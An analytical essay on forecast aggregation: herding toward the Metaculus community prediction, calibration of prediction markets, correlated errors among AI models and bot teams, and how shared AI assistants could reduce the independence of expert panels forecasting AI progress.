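### When forecasters can see the crowd

On Metaculus, a website where people forecast thousands of questions and build up a public record, the crowd's current answer is a shared source. The site combines everyone's forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. On many questions Metaculus hides this median at first, so only forecasts made after it is revealed can draw on it.

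The community prediction on Metaculus has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016, so once it is visible, a user with no information of their own can expect a good score by copying it. Metaculus partly counters this by often calculating a separate score from the forecasts that stand when the community prediction is revealed, before anyone can copy it.

Forecasters who copy the current median don't change it, but they can stop it from moving when new evidence arrives. Suppose five people forecast blind and say 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Four others then find new evidence and say 60%. The median of the nine forecasts is 50%. If 20 people had copied the original median of 30% before the new evidence arrived, the median of all 29 would still be 30%, and it would look better supported because more people had given it. Weighting recent forecasts more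 heavily reduces this inertia, but it also makes the blind forecasts, which hold the most independent information, count for less over time.

On Estimize, hiding the crowd's answer made the consensus more accurate. No comparable trial has measured this effect on Metaculus, whose users may be better at judging when to ignore the crowd.

### A million resolved forecasts

Crowds still forecast ordinary questions well when their members can see the crowd's forecast. In October 2026 the journal *PNAS* published a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues of 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The questions covered twelve subjects over ten years and ran from a few hours to several years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the main finding that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the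 time. *The knowability of the future*, the study's preprint, also reports that the forecasts were well calibrated early, while information was still scarce.

The platforms were less reliable within some subjects. Their probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events connected with elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language account of the study. Errors like these can cancel out in the total. If a platform gives a 40% chance to each of 100 conflicts and 100 election results, and 30 of the conflicts and 50 of the election results happen, then 80 of the 200 events happen. That matches the 40% forecast overall, although the platform is wrong by ten percentage points on each subject.

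The result for technology is compatible with the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, as both groups in the XPT did. The broad technology category can include many product launches and company deadlines that slip, and a crowd that expects too many of these to happen on time may still underestimate AI's abilities. An organiser who lowered all AI forecasts to correct for the bias in technology forecasts could therefore make them worse.

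Good calibration is also weak evidence of how much a crowd knows. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, imagines a sports market that gives every team a 50% chance of winning. This market is perfectly calibrated, because half of all teams win, but its forecasts are useless. A market that gave one team in each game a 100% chance of winning and was wrong in 1% of games would be less well calibrated, but it would have a better Brier score (0.01 instead of 0.25).

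The study also doesn't measure independence. A crowd can be well calibrated because a few well-informed people set the price and everyone else follows, which works as long as those few are right. On a prediction market, anyone who thinks those few are wrong can make money within months by betting against them, but nobody can collect soon on a bet about AI in 2060.

### Three AI models with nearly the same errors

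To test how much consulting more than one AI model adds, Spiro gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are made by different companies. Each model saw each question and its background and replied with a single probability.

The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. By the formula for correlated errors, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro's own figure is 1.3). The models had probably seen some of the outcomes in their training data, but removing the 154 most suspect questions left the average correlation almost unchanged at 0.78.

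Spiro compares this with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That probably exaggerates the contrast, because part of the correlation on yes-or-no questions comes from the outcomes themselves. If two people independently answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions. The models also had to answer without explaining their reasoning, which may have hidden differences between them.

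The three models are also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, and all three were far less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 against 0.08. Newer models may have more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design.

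The models' mistakes also resembled people's. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the three models. The comparison covers only 16 questions, but it fits Spiro's suggestion that models learn human biases from human writing. A forecaster who shared this bias would have seen it supported by all three models' forecasts.

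Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy AI. He compared the crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release on 179 questions that were open at both times. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts. But those forecasts tended to lie in the direction of the eventual outcome, so the crowd could have moved that way just by following the news. After adjusting for each question's outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 percentage points towards the models for every ten points between its earlier forecast and theirs, which could easily be due to chance.

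The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't show that there was none. The plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 0.73 points for every ten, and even the top of that range is small. However, the later forecasts came from early 2023, when few people can have relied on AI for forecasting and the models that Spiro used to measure AI's influence didn't exist yet. The result is therefore very weak evidence about what forecasters do now.

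### AI forecasters near human parity

In 2023 a forecaster had little reason to defer to a chatbot. By 2026 AI systems built for forecasting had roughly caught up with the best people on short-range questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of them.

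Metaculus also runs a regular contest between AI bots and ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives average scores for teams of bots, where zero means a tie with the professionals. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. The last column shows what each score means for an event that happened after the professionals had given it an 80% chance.

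| Team | Score against the professionals | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best bots | −0.26 | 79.8% |
| All 274 bots | −12.08 | 70.9% |

The ten best bots together did about as well as the professionals, and adding the other 264 made the team much worse. Many of the added bots were weaker, but averaging would have removed nearly all of their errors if those errors had been independent, with no overall bias. The larger team would then have done worse than the ten best only if its members' typical error variance was more than about 27 times as large. It is more likely that the weaker bots share errors, including a tendency for their combined forecast to stay too close to 50%.

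Many of the bots in the spring contest shared a prompt or a model. Metaculus itself ran 65 of them, all with the same prompt. The ten highest-placed outside teams that answered a survey all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used the same version, GPT-5.4.

Mixing models still helps. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) examined how best to allocate a fixed number of AI forecasts on each question. With five forecasts, the most accurate allocation divided them among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and a specially trained model. Asking one model repeatedly seems to add less as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites an experiment on rough numerical estimates. Taking the median of 30 attempts by the same model greatly improved the results of weak models but didn't improve those of the strongest.

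Some AI forecasters follow the human crowd. About half of ForecastBench consists of questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and a system that can see the current price can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection to the claim of parity between AI and human forecasters, arguing that an AI tied to market prices "will move when the market moves", even if the market is overreacting to news. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the point matters for pooling because averaging a market price with an AI forecast that copies it counts the same opinion twice.

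Human and AI forecasters also seem to share a tendency to underestimate AI's progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best of both have done so every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts he mentions don't think forecasters have a real problem here, and one forecast can't settle the question. Still, an organiser who added AI forecasters to a panel to correct its members' errors about AI might get more of the same errors.

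### When panelists ask the same assistant

An AI assistant can affect a panel in the same way as the public report that 300 experts read in an earlier example. Suppose the experts' own errors again have a standard deviation of ten years, and each expert gives a fifth of the weight to an assistant whose error has the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of each expert's error falls to 8.2 years, but the panel's combined forecast becomes less accurate.

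| What the 300 experts consult | Standard deviation of the panel's average |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 7 months |
| The same assistant | 2.1 years |
| Three assistants with independent errors, 100 experts each | 1.2 years |
| Three assistants with errors correlated at 0.77, 100 experts each | 1.9 years |

Using three assistants instead of one hardly helps if their errors are as similar as Spiro found. The last row is only a rough guide, because a correlation measured on yes-or-no questions may not apply to dates.

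The size of the assistant's own error matters more. If that error had a standard deviation of two years instead of ten, the panel's would stay at about seven months even if every expert used the assistant. Experts could then consult it with little harm to the average, and they would probably want to give it more weight. AI assistants may already be that accurate on some subjects, but nobody has shown that they are on the long-range future of AI, the subject of these panels. They may also be weaker at conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these about a year earlier.

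Experts can pick up an assistant's errors without asking it for a forecast. Someone who asks it to summarise recent research, or to explain what a question means, may get the same selection of papers or the same reading as others who ask. People who work on AI safety also sit on many of the expert panels. Alexander thinks automated forecasts could quickly enter decisions about AI policy and grants, because people in the field take forecasting unusually seriously.

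It isn't clear whether any of the main AI panels records its members' use of AI. Spiro suggests that regulators consider requiring disclosure when a forecast has serious consequences. A panel would need to ask only which assistant each expert used, whether they consulted it before or after forming a first estimate, and what number it gave, if any. The organiser could also put the whole questionnaire to the leading assistants on the day it opens and keep their answers for comparison. A drift towards those answers would not prove copying, for the same reason as in Spiro's study. A better test would be to ask a random half of the panel to answer without AI.

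The XPT and AI Impacts' 2022 survey offer a partial baseline because their forecasters had not all consulted the same chatbot, though they may have had other influences in common. The survey ran in the summer of 2022, and the XPT ended that October, a month before ChatGPT came out.
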